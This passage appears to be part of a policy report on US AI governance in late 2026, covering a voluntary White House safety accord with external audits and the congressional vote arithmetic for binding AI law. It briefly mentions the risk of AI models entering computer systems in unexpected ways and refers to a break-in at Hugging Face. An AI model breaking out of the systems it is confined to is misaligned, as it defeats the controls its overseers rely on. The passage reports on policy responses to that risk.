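American policy has since moved towards outside audits. In September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. On 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By then they will also announce how they plan to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, and minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the plans must cover cyber and biological security. The companies made these promises in response to break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but they will choose their own auditors.

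A binding law would have to come from Congress. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, writes that after November's elections Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even with every Democrat in favor, an override could need as many as 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as a duty to report incidents to Congress. Until Congress acts, federal and state governments must rely mainly on older laws to compel American labs, such as the export controls that Commerce used in June and the consumer-protection law under which California is suing OpenAI.
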